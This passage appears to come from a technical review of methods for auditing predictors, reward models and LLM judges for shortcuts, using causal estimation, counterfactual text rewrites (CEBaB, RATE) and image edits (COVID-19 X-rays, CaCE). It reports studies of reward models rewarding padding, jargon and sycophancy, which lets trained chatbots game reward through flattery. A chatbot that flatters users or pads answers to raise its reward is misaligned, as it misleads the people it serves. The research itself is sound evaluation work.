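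Other work on prior-fitted networks describes the same dependence. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) says that earlier networks for causal effects give a single number without indicating whether the data can support it. According to *ProximalFM* (2026), if the data do not determine a quantity, the uncertainty such a network learns about it would reflect only the choice of prior. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) trained networks on simulations with the wrong causal structure for the test data, and these networks had consistently larger errors.

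The prior can bias the estimate even when every confounder is recorded. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) finds that if most of the simulated training systems have little confounding, the network may underestimate confounding in new data, and that this bias fades very slowly with more data or not at all. A prior-fitted network therefore still depends on causal knowledge, and whoever writes the simulator supplies it, usually without having seen the auditor's problem.

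### Leaving the simulator

FADO's scores on simulated systems might also depend on artifacts of the simulation. In many simulated systems, each variable adds its own noise to what it inherits from its causes, so variance grows along the causal order. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) showed that sorting variables by variance can therefore recover much of the causal order, and that some well-regarded algorithms may have been relying on this. FADO puts every column on the same scale, which removes the differences in variance.

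Rescaling does not remove a second, subtler pattern, in which variables late in the causal order also tend to be easier to predict from all the others. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) found that this pattern is typically strongest in graphs where each arrow is drawn at random, independently of the others, which is how FADO's simulator draws its graphs. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) proposes a generator meant to avoid both patterns, but *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) reports that this generator produces the second pattern in reverse in dense graphs. Testing FADO on systems without either pattern would show how much of its accuracy comes from them.

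Some evidence suggests that tests on random graphs overstate FADO's advantage over plain correlation. When Flaxman and colleagues replaced the random graph with a published network of 11 signaling proteins and kept the rest of the simulation, FADO's correlation with the true effects was 0.95, compared with 0.88 for plain correlation. FADO had lost most of its usual advantage.

Flaxman and colleagues also tried FADO on real outcomes. In a marketing experiment, a retailer randomly chose which customers would receive an e-mail about men's merchandise, and recorded who visited its website. Because the e-mail was assigned at random, its true effect is known to be +0.22 on FADO's scale. They added several decoy columns whose true effect is 0. One was an outcome leak, a noisy copy of the outcome. Leaks like this get into real datasets when someone records a column after the event. Another was a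 proxy, a column correlated with the e-mail.

| Column | True effect | FADO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | +0.22 | −0.01 | −0.06 to +0.09 |
| Outcome leak | 0 | +1.03 | +0.67 to +1.32 |
| Proxy for the e-mail | 0 | +0.16 | +0.02 to +0.36 |

A predictor trained on the same columns relied almost entirely on the leak, and both SHAP and FADO ranked the leak first. An auditor who took FADO's figure as the true effect would have concluded that the predictor's reliance on the leak was justified. Yet the leak has the structure Y → X₁, for which FADO correctly gave 0.00 in simulation. FADO may have failed here because visiting the website is a yes-or-no outcome, while the training simulations appear to use continuous outcomes.

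A test on the light tunnel, a laboratory box of lamps, filters and sensors, gave a similar result. A computer can randomize the tunnel's settings, so the effect of every component can be measured. FADO gave its highest score, 0.92, to an infrared sensor that has no effect on the outcome. It gave 0.66 to the blue light, the strongest real cause, whose true effect was 1.70. Ordinary adjustment with the known causal graph gave 0.03 for the sensor and 1.58 for the blue light. Flaxman and colleagues attribute FADO's error to the lamps and filters almost completely determining the sensor's reading. In this test, the misleading columns did stand out by their error bars.

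FADO did better on 124 randomized trials, where its estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results. But each trial result was just the difference in average outcomes between the two groups. These trials are an easy case for causal inference because randomization removes the confounding that makes an audit difficult.

### Two kinds of failure under hidden confounding

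The test most similar to the watermark case used real patient characteristics with simulated outcomes. Flaxman and colleagues added a column that was a noisy copy of a hidden confounder. The column's true effect is 0, and each figure below is the average size of the estimated effect.

| Type of outcome | Plain correlation | FADO | Regression on all columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.04 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
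| Mixed nonlinear | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| With interactions | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

FADO removes roughly a third of the spurious association. Ordinary regression removes more, because the real causes in the table account for part of what the decoy would otherwise explain.

When tone was hidden, AutoACER's estimators removed none of the spurious correlation, so an auditor would see no gap between that correlation and the estimated effect. The estimators were still accurate for the real cause.

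FADO's averaging leaves part of the gap visible, but it also shrinks the estimated effects of real causes. If a predictor had learned the plain association in each case, the estimated gap for the decoy with a linear outcome would be 1.04 − 0.75 = 0.29, when the real gap is 1.04. For the direct cause among the five small structures, it would be 1.34 − 0.66 = 0.68, when the real gap is 0. The figures come from different simulations, so the comparison is rough, but an auditor who ranked features by estimated gap could put a real cause above a shortcut.

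Flaxman and colleagues compared FADO with do-Shapley, which scores features by the effects of interventions and requires the true causal system as an input. On linear systems without hidden confounders, FADO did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.99 against do-Shapley's 0.95. Having the causal model made a large difference when there was a hidden confounder. FADO's correlation fell to 0.80, while do-Shapley's was 0.94.

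## Experiments that rewrite text for models and for people

The true effect of a feature in a real restaurant review or chatbot answer is unknown, because no simulator produced the text. But a text, unlike a patient, is easy to change. An experimenter can alter one property, keep the rest the same, and compare the model's scores for the two versions, which form a counterfactual pair. The average difference in score across pairs is the property's effect on the prediction.

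If the outcome is a reader's judgement, such as a star rating or a choice between two answers, the experimenter can show the same pairs to people. The average difference in their judgements is the feature's effect on the outcome. The experimenter doesn't need a causal graph, because they set the feature directly. But the edits must change only the intended property, and the readers' judgement must be the outcome the auditor cares about.

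### Restaurant reviews edited by hand

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote the reviews as if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different and everything else the same. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. In the paper's toy example, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter gets four stars. The rating drops to two stars when the review is edited to call the lobster terrible, and to three when the lobster isn't mentioned.

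Five workers then labelled each aspect of every text as positive, negative or not mentioned, and five workers rated each text from one to five stars. The majority label matched the goal of the edit 99% of the time. Two versions of a review counted as a pair only if their labels differed on exactly one aspect. This excludes edits that change what the review says about both the food and the service, but it allows edits that also change the length or tone, and many edits replaced most of the original wording.

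Abraham and colleagues define the effect of a change as the difference in rating between the two texts of a pair, averaged over all pairs with that change. They report it for the readers' ratings and for the predictions of BERT, an early language model that they trained to predict the star rating. The table shows the effects of changing an aspect from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Effect on readers' rating (stars) | Effect on BERT's prediction (stars) | Gap |
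|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | +0.06 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | +0.44 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | +0.34 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | +0.03 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects. That seems fair for food and noise but generous for service, where BERT responds almost one and a half times as strongly as readers do. BERT also responds less strongly than readers to some edits. Removing a complaint about the food without adding praise raises the readers' rating by 1.37 stars but BERT's prediction by only 1.00.

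Some of these gaps may come from comparing different reviews. The human figures cover the whole collection, while BERT's presumably come from reviews held out of training, and the effects vary a good deal from one set of reviews to another. Removing a complaint about service raises the readers' rating by 0.91, and adding praise where service wasn't mentioned raises it by 0.53. These add up to 1.44, but the rise is only 0.98 in pairs that go straight from complaint to praise. An auditor should therefore calculate the human and BERT effects from the same pairs.

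The outcome in this experiment is how a reader rates the text. Editing the review cannot show whether the original diner would have been happier with a politer waiter.

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB mainly to test methods that estimate a feature's effect on a prediction without edited texts. Some of these methods fit a simpler model to the predictions, and others look for the feature in the network's internal representation and remove it. The researchers compared each method's estimate with the actual change in BERT's output for each pair. As a baseline, they took another review that already had the desired combination of aspects and subtracted the original review's prediction from its prediction. Most of the methods did no better than this baseline. When an auditor can produce a real edited text, running the model on it is safer.

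### Rewriting twice

Editing thousands of texts by hand is slow, so later experiments use language models. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, for about $60, to test reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, as a proxy for human preference. If it rewards the wrong property, the chatbot will learn to produce that property.

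Comparing a reward model's average scores for long and short answers doesn't establish whether the model favors length, because long answers may have something else in common, such as accuracy. Reber and colleagues call this kind of comparison, which measures an association, the naive method.

Rewriting each answer removes this problem but introduces another, because language models tidy up what they rewrite. One film review in the study begins with a vowel and is full of typos, such as "wsa" for "was". GPT-4o was told only to make the review begin with a consonant, but it also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers a review's reward by 2 points.

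RATE (short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) avoids this by never using the original's score. For an answer y that has the feature, the procedure is:

1. Ask the language model for a version without the feature, y₀.
2. Ask it to rewrite y₀ so that the feature returns, which gives y₀₁.
3. Calculate f(y₀₁) − f(y₀), where f is the reward model.

For an answer that lacks the feature, the same steps run in the opposite direction. The estimate is the average over all answers. In the film review, the second rewrite begins with a vowel again but keeps the corrected spelling, and its reward is −5.6. The difference in reward between the two rewrites is 0, as it should be.

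Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average under two assumptions. Let A be the feature, Z everything the rewriter never changes (such as the topic), and S the other properties it may change (such as spelling).

- The rewriter's side changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether it adds or removes the feature, the new S comes from the same distribution.
- The side properties simply add to the reward, so that f(y) = g(A, Z) + h(S) for a given prompt.

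If S′ and S″ are the side properties after one and two rewrites, then

f(y₀₁) − f(y₀) = g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + h(S″) − h(S′).

S′ and S″ have the same distribution, so the last two terms cancel on average, leaving only the effect of the feature. Comparing the original with one rewrite leaves h(S) − h(S′), which does not cancel if the rewriter has improved the text.

The published examples show the cancellation and one way it can fail. When asked to make a chatbot's reply more positive, GPT-4o turned a confused request for clarification about "task rabbit" into an explanation of the service. The reward rose by 0.031, probably mostly because the new reply answered the question. The second rewrite made the tone negative again but kept the explanation, so the double comparison gives an effect of only 0.014 for tone.

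In another example, the first rewrite made the text negative by turning a list of what a criminal-justice degree can offer into a list of what it cannot. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the positive version. RATE would count the difference of 0.070 as an effect of sentiment, although the negative version also says something different about the degree, and is probably false. The second rewrite reverses this change in content along with the sentiment, which breaks the first assumption, and further rewrites would not cancel its effect.

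### Testing RATE where the answer is known

To check RATE, Reber and colleagues added typing errors to film reviews that begin with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. The first letter should have almost no effect on the reward. As they added more errors, the estimated penalty for beginning with a vowel grew under both the naive method and the single rewrite, but RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

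The next test used a sentiment classifier in place of the reward model. Its output should depend on whether a review is positive, not on how long it is. Reber and colleagues selected film reviews so that length and sentiment were unrelated in one dataset and increasingly associated in the others. In the last dataset, every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive method increasingly attributed the effect of sentiment to length. The single rewrite gave estimates near zero that drifted downward as the association grew, while RATE's estimates stayed near zero throughout.

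That last dataset has no overlap, so back-door adjustment would be impossible. Rewriting the text creates the missing combinations, which is an advantage over observed data when a shortcut is strong.

On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive measurement. One of the models they tested, from NCSOFT, was trained to avoid several biases of an earlier model, including one towards length. By RATE's estimates, the improvement in length bias was smaller than it first appeared, and the training may have made the model penalize complexity.

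These results concern only the effect on the prediction. Reber and colleagues state that RATE measures a reward model's response without reference to the task the model will be used for. The correct response is obvious for the first letter of a review, but not for length. A longer answer may be padded or may contain something useful, so a positive effect of length on the reward could be a fault or a correct judgement. The choice of feature is also limited, because some texts lack the feature to be changed. A neutral question about folding clothes has no sentiment to reverse, and GPT-4o's attempt to reverse it described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". Changing "race" in tweets is a similarly ill-defined intervention.

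### Showing the same pairs to people and reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed RATE-style pairs to people as well as models. They studied five properties of chatbot answers: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each property. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as one about whether modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used mostly human-written questions about language research.

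GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the property, and then rewrote it again to weaken the property. Three people compared the two rewrites, and the majority decided which was better. For four of the properties, the judges were paid participants in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific. Judging vagueness required expertise, so three of the researchers did it. The models were four reward models, all trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, and three chatbots acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded).

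The next table shows how often people and the reward models chose the version with more of the property. If the property made no difference, they would choose that version half the time.

| Property | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Structure | about the same as the models | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | far less often than the models | about 61% |
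| Sycophancy | about 50% | somewhat less often than people |

People like lists about as much as the reward models do, so there is no gap to explain for structure. The models seem nearly indifferent to jargon, but people dislike it, and the gap is 27 percentage points. Without the human data, an auditor would probably judge both wrongly, picking structure as the worst shortcut and passing jargon as harmless. Length affects people's and the models' choices in opposite directions. Even a reward model that ignored length, choosing each version half the time, would differ from people by 16 points.

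The finding on length is consistent with that of Reber and colleagues, who tested other reward models and found that length had a smaller effect than naive measurement implied. It also shows that a modest effect on the prediction can still be in the wrong direction. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so the extra words were mostly padding. People might well prefer a longer answer that contained more information.

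The chatbots acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Their choices also differed widely from people's on length and vagueness.

Equal percentages can hide disagreement about individual pairs, as averages did for "was" and "wasn't" in Eisenstein's restaurant reviews. On sycophancy, the reward models and people chose each version at similar overall rates but disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs. A model choosing at random would disagree with people on about 50%.

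Part of that disagreement comes from noise in the human judgments. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Their scores imply that the three judges were unanimous on about 57% of the pairs for vagueness, 22% for sycophancy and 16% for length. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, though the judges could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. The majority's verdict on a single pair is therefore unreliable for length and sycophancy, but the overall rates are more dependable. The human rates for length and jargon come from about 90 pairs each and have margins of error of roughly 10 and 8 points, well below the gaps.

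Some of the rewrites also changed more than one thing. In the paper's example for vagueness, the vague version is a bulleted list and the specific one is ordinary prose. Reward models strongly prefer lists, so their apparent preference for vagueness may partly be a preference for structure. GPT-4o may well add lists when it broadens an answer and remove them when it narrows one, and double rewriting would not cancel that side change. For structure, the paper's appendix prints an instruction about removing flattery where the second rewrite's instruction should be. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the experiment used that instruction, the 89.5% figure would not measure a preference for lists.

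### Where the reward models' preferences came from

To find where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. Each example contains a preferred answer and a rejected one. The preferred answer was the one with jargon in 54.4% of the examples where only one answer contained jargon, and the structured one in 65.5% of those where only one was structured.

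Jargon looks like a classic shortcut. In the training data, it is associated with preferred answers, perhaps because people who know a subject use its vocabulary. When jargon is the only difference between two answers, people choose the one with jargon 20.9% of the time. The rate for reward models is 47.5%, which is much closer to the association in their training data than to the effect on people.

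Length is harder to explain this way. On the edited pairs, it had a correlation of −0.09 with human choices and 0.67 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues report a similar correlation with human choices in the training examples. If longer answers did not win more often in training, the models' preference for them must have another source, such as the language models from which developers built the reward models, or an interaction with other features. They describe the models as amplifying subtle patterns in the data, but the pattern they found for length slightly favors shorter answers. Retraining a reward model on data without the imbalance would test the explanation better than correlations do.

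Their proposed fix also changes the training data. They took training examples in which neither answer had the unwanted property, had GPT-4o add the property to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these edited examples per property. The next table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Property | Change in how often models choose it | Change in disagreement with people |
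|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The fix clearly brought the models closer to people on jargon and vagueness. On length, it changed the overall rate, but any improvement on individual pairs is too small to distinguish from noise. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the jargon rate to about 23%, close to the human 20.9%, and the length rate to 45.2%, still above the human 33.7%.

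The estimates for structure and sycophancy suggest more disagreement. The reason is that the added examples always put the property in the losing answer, whatever people think of it, so training lowers the rate even where there was no gap. The penalty that Kumar and colleagues used has a similar weakness because, as printed, it also discourages reliance on real causes. An auditor should measure the gap for each property before removing anything.

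### Explanations tested by editing

Such experiments only test properties that someone thought of in advance. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to propose the properties. The language model receives two answers and the reward model's preference between them, and produces explanations such as "the reward model favors step-by-step instructions".

He and colleagues then tested each explanation with two rewrites. One added the property to the answer with the lower reward, which should raise its score, and the other removed it from the answer with the higher reward, which should lower its score. They trained the explainer further, using the explanations that passed both tests as good examples and those that failed as bad examples.

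On one reward model, FsfairX, 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of properties. Across three reward models, the trained explainers' pass rates ranged from 38% to 48%. Even at the highest rate, more than half of the proposed explanations failed, so each one should be tested before anyone accepts it.

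Each test compares an original answer with a single rewrite, a comparison that proved unreliable for Reber and colleagues. If the rewriter also polishes the text, the score will tend to rise whether the edit adds or removes the property. This makes the addition test easier to pass and the removal test harder, so requiring explanations to pass both gives some protection. Consistent with this, more explanations passed the addition test than the removal test in most comparisons.

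He and colleagues then looked for shortcuts in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 pairs of answers they identified six suspect habits:

- rewarding padding
- rewarding polished or prestigious wording
- rewarding answers that repeat the user's own details
- rewarding answers that go beyond the question
- rewarding assertive phrasing
- rewarding numerical statements of uncertainty

The tests show that the reward model responds to these properties. Calling them shortcuts also requires showing that they do not make an answer better, but a language model selected them, and no human ratings support its selection. For padding, the choices that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected support the claim. The claim is more doubtful for numerical uncertainty. In the paper's example, the edited answer adds a confidence of 80–90% that nothing in the question justifies, and a reward model should not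 favor that. But a forecast with a well-founded range is more useful than one without, so training a reward model to ignore all such ranges would make it worse.

Further training against the six habits raised scores on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks. FsfairX went from 70.2 to 77.8 and RM-Mistral-7B from 70.2 to 78.7, while a newer, stronger model from the Skywork series gained only one point. As a control, He and colleagues also trained each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data, which alone produced 60–70% of the improvement. On a second test of bias, the targeted data had a clearer advantage for the two older models. For example, FsfairX improved by 7.8 points with targeted data and by 2.5 with ordinary data.

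### Changing only the source label

Some experiments need no human raters because their design fixes the true effect at zero. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied language models that judge which of two summaries is better. They changed only the label naming each summary's source, which was either a language model or an older kind of program. A label cannot make a summary more accurate or complete, so the model's verdict should not depend on the labels.

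The label is still a tempting shortcut for judging quality. Before adding controls, Tapwal and colleagues found that judges often preferred the summaries by language models, and that these summaries often were better. The source of a summary is therefore a confounder, because it affects both the label and the quality. To remove real differences in quality, most of the experiments used two paraphrases of one summary, written by the same language model.

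Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged the pairs without labels, with labels, with the labels swapped, and with an impressive but meaningless badge. In another condition, the judge first received swapped labels and then the correct ones. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed their verdict after this correction in 76–85% of cases, although the summaries had not changed. This is the paper's most striking result, but it lacks a control. Language models sometimes change an answer when someone merely questions it, so the experiment should have included a second request for a verdict with the labels unchanged.

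The other results are harder to interpret. Tapwal and colleagues report the share of movement in the verdicts that went in the direction the label favored. With the original labels and an ordinary prompt, this share was 1.00 for every judge, but it would be 1.00 even if the labels changed only one verdict in a hundred, as long as that one followed the label. When the labels were swapped, the share fell to about 0. A judge that relied on the labels should have followed them to the other summary, so the first result may reflect something other than what the labels said, such as a tendency to choose the summary in a particular position. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

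Two changes to the prompt had opposite effects. When judges had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, they became more susceptible to padding. Adding redundant text to one summary shifted 9–14% of verdicts towards it, compared with 4–11% under the ordinary prompt. When judges instead had to write notes with quotations from the texts and score the summaries from those notes alone, the shift was at most 2%. These judges also changed their verdict in only 5–22% of cases after the labels were corrected. Part of the improvement comes from ties, because judges with notes declared 82–94% of the unlabelled pairs equal, which is the right answer for two paraphrases, while judges with the ordinary prompt almost never did.

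The method extends to any cue outside the text, such as an author's name or an award. It cannot cover properties of the text itself, such as jargon and length, because changing them changes what the reader gets. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that their true effect is zero, and someone has to judge the result.

### Whether human preference is the right standard

People may share the weakness the audit is meant to detect. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

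Suppose flattery adds nothing to an answer, so a flattering version and a plain one should each win half the time, but people and the reward model both choose the flattering version 70% of the time. The gap between them is zero, so the reward model passes the audit even though it will train a chatbot to flatter. A diagnostic model that had inherited its annotators' shortcut would pass for the same reason. On this view, the similar rates for sycophancy in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues are not reassuring, because the reward models may have accurately learned a human failing.

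People may not be so easily flattered. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports that people preferred substance to flattery by 2.5 to 1, based on more than 100,000 comparisons in which they talked to two anonymous chatbots and chose between them. Prolific recruits people for such studies, so it has an interest in the value of human judgement. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people were evenly divided on sycophancy and rejected most of the padding and jargon.

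This reply is only partial, because Prolific also reports that models trained on the pooled comparisons still learn sycophancy. That can happen if people reward substance more than flattery but still reward flattery a little. A model trained on their choices will learn both rewards, and a chatbot trained to maximize that model's score can then raise it through flattery as well as substance.

If a reward model is meant to predict which answer people will choose, then human choice is the outcome by definition, and a model that matches people's taste for flattery has made no error. Whether developers should train chatbots to produce what people choose is a separate question about the target, which comparing effects cannot answer. But when people reject jargon and the reward model does not, the model is wrong about what people choose, regardless of what counts as a good answer.

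An auditor who wants a different target has to collect different judgements, for example from experts instead of the crowd. Experts judged vagueness, where agreement was highest, but they were the researchers themselves, who knew what they hoped to find. Independent specialists would have been more convincing. Judgements also depend on how the answers are shown. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a property more when it is the main difference between two answers, so a reader who sees only one answer may mind jargon less than the 20.9% implies.

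For questions with a checkable answer, correctness can replace preference as the outcome. Rewriting a correct answer in a flattering tone leaves it correct, so flattery has no effect on that outcome, and any consistent rise in the reward is a gap. This works even when people would prefer the flattering answer. It does not work for requests for advice, poems or opinions about modern art, where the only available outcome is what some group of readers thinks of the answer.

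## Experiments that edit images or retrain the model

Removing a feature from an image is usually harder than removing one from text. A complaint about the waiter can be deleted from a restaurant review in seconds, but to remove a cardiac pacemaker from a chest X-ray, the editor has to replace many pixels with the tissue that would have been visible behind the device. If the replacement looks unnatural, the predictor may respond to that instead of to the missing pacemaker. Editing most image features therefore requires a generative model, a program that has learned from examples to produce realistic images, and any errors it makes carry over into the audit.

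The true effect of a feature is sometimes easier to establish for images than for text. Lettering on a scan, like a watermark, has a true effect of zero, so if editing it consistently changes the prediction, the model's effect differs from the true effect.

### COVID-19 X-rays edited by hand

Lettering is also easy to cut and paste. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee made these edits to test their COVID-19 detectors. Developers of such detectors had often taken X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of people without the disease from another. DeGrave and colleagues did the same, combining 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center. Any systematic difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore perfectly separates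 the X-rays with COVID-19 from those without it.

Their network performed very well on held-out X-rays from this dataset, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia, Spain. Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers trained on the Spanish X-rays and tested on the first dataset, even though the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. Simpler networks did no better. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so a difference in how the two datasets defined a case does not explain it.

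To find out what the network was using, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps of the pixels that most influenced its output. These often highlighted the laterality marker, a letter that labels the patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped the markers of one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, and the latter change multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log-odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where shoulders tend to appear in the COVID-19 collection, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

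These figures come from individual images, so they show that the network responds to markers and shoulders but do not estimate an average effect. Shoulder position is also less clearly a shortcut than the markers are, because illness can affect how a patient is positioned for an X-ray, and position may then be a stable sign of the disease, like lung opacity. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in positioning in both datasets, and networks could also recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. The researchers therefore warned that a test on outside data can miss shortcuts.

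Other differences between sources are invisible to a casual reader. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19* (2023) found that sharpness and contrast distinguish positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This test examines only the data, so it shows that a shortcut is available without showing that any particular model uses it.

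DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative model to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, the markers and the borders of the image together. Their classifier assigned the altered images to the new class, but the experiment could not show how much of the change in classification was due to the markers. Auditing one feature requires a generator that changes only that feature.

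### Generating both versions of an image

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) proposed such a generator in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They call the effect of an image feature (a "concept") on the prediction the causal concept effect, or CaCE. They add a symbol, g, for the process that produces the images, because the effect depends on the editing method. For example, pasting one stock picture of a car into every street scene may change the predictions by a different amount than adding the kinds of cars that usually appear, in their usual places.

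Goyal and colleagues approximate g with a conditional variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. Both also receive the image's class and a label for whether the feature is present, so the decoder learns what each label contributes to the picture. The method can then estimate CaCE in two ways:

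- Draw a random code, decode it once with the feature and once without, and compare the classifier's outputs for the two generated images.
- Encode a real image, decode it with the feature's label reversed, and compare the classifier's outputs for the real image and the generated one.

To check the estimates, the researchers built images in which they could change the feature exactly. In one dataset, the classifier distinguishes horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the feature is the bar's color. In another, it distinguishes bathrooms from showers, and the feature is an object pasted into the photograph. The classifiers ignored the object when the classes were easy to tell apart, so the researchers picked two rooms that are easy to confuse.

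The table compares the exact effect on the prediction with the two estimates and with the plain difference in average prediction between images with and without the feature.

| Task | Share of each class with the feature | Exact effect | Two generated images | Real and generated image | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
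| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

Comparing two generated images works well throughout. Comparing a real image with a generated one often gives about half the exact effect, or less. One likely reason is that the generated image also differs from the original in other ways, such as blur. Double rewriting solves this problem for text.

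The order reversed on photographs of celebrities, where the comparison with real images came closer to the reference value for the effect of blonde hair. But nobody can change hair color exactly in an existing photograph, so Goyal and colleagues took the reference from another generator, StarGAN, whose output they also compared with the real photographs. The agreement may partly reflect this shared method.

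Goyal and colleagues also compared CaCE with TCAV, a popular score for concepts. As Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, TCAV finds the direction in a network's internal activity that separates images with the concept from images without it. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for that class. If two properties usually occur together, their directions may be similar, and the network can appear to use both when it uses only one. This happened in the bar images when 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. The network ignored color, so the exact effect was zero, but TCAV gave color the maximum score of 1.

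That example is convincing, but the numerical comparisons are less fair to TCAV. A TCAV score is a share of images, not a change in probability, and users are supposed to compare it with the scores of random concepts, not with zero. A score of 0.76 for a feature with no effect (first row of the table) therefore does not mean that TCAV overestimated the effect by 0.76.

### When the generator has learned the same correlation

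The generator also learns from images, often the same ones as the classifier. If cars and bicycles usually appear together in those images, a generator used to add a bicycle may also add a car, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. The audit then relies on a generator that may have learned the correlation it is supposed to break.

Suppose a predictor detects enlarged hearts from the heart's outline and does not use pacemakers. Removing only the pacemaker from a scan would leave its output unchanged. But if pacemakers and enlarged hearts occurred together in the generator's training data, the generator may also shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker. If this happens in 40% of the scans and lowers the predicted probability by 0.5 in each of them, the measured average effect will be 0.20, which would wrongly suggest that the predictor uses pacemakers as a shortcut. Incomplete edits can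 instead hide a real shortcut. If the predictor does rely on pacemakers and the generator leaves half of them visible, the measured effect will be about half the true effect.

More scans will not solve the overlap problem if every pacemaker in them accompanies an enlarged heart, because the generator cannot learn which pixels belong to the device and which to the disease. Even a 99-to-1 imbalance did little harm in the experiments with bars and rooms, but those experiments used a simple feature, either a plain color or an identical object in a fixed place. Giving the generator the class label also helps, since it can attribute the look of the disease to that label.

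Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks, which they tested on images of colored digits. The first measures the effect of the digit itself, which should be large for a digit classifier. It was 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2. The second measures the effect of a random label attached to the images. It was 0.003, close to the correct value of zero. A generator that shrinks hearts could pass both checks. The random label is unrelated to everything else in the images, so the generator has nothing to confuse it with.

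### Removing pacemakers, drains and rulers

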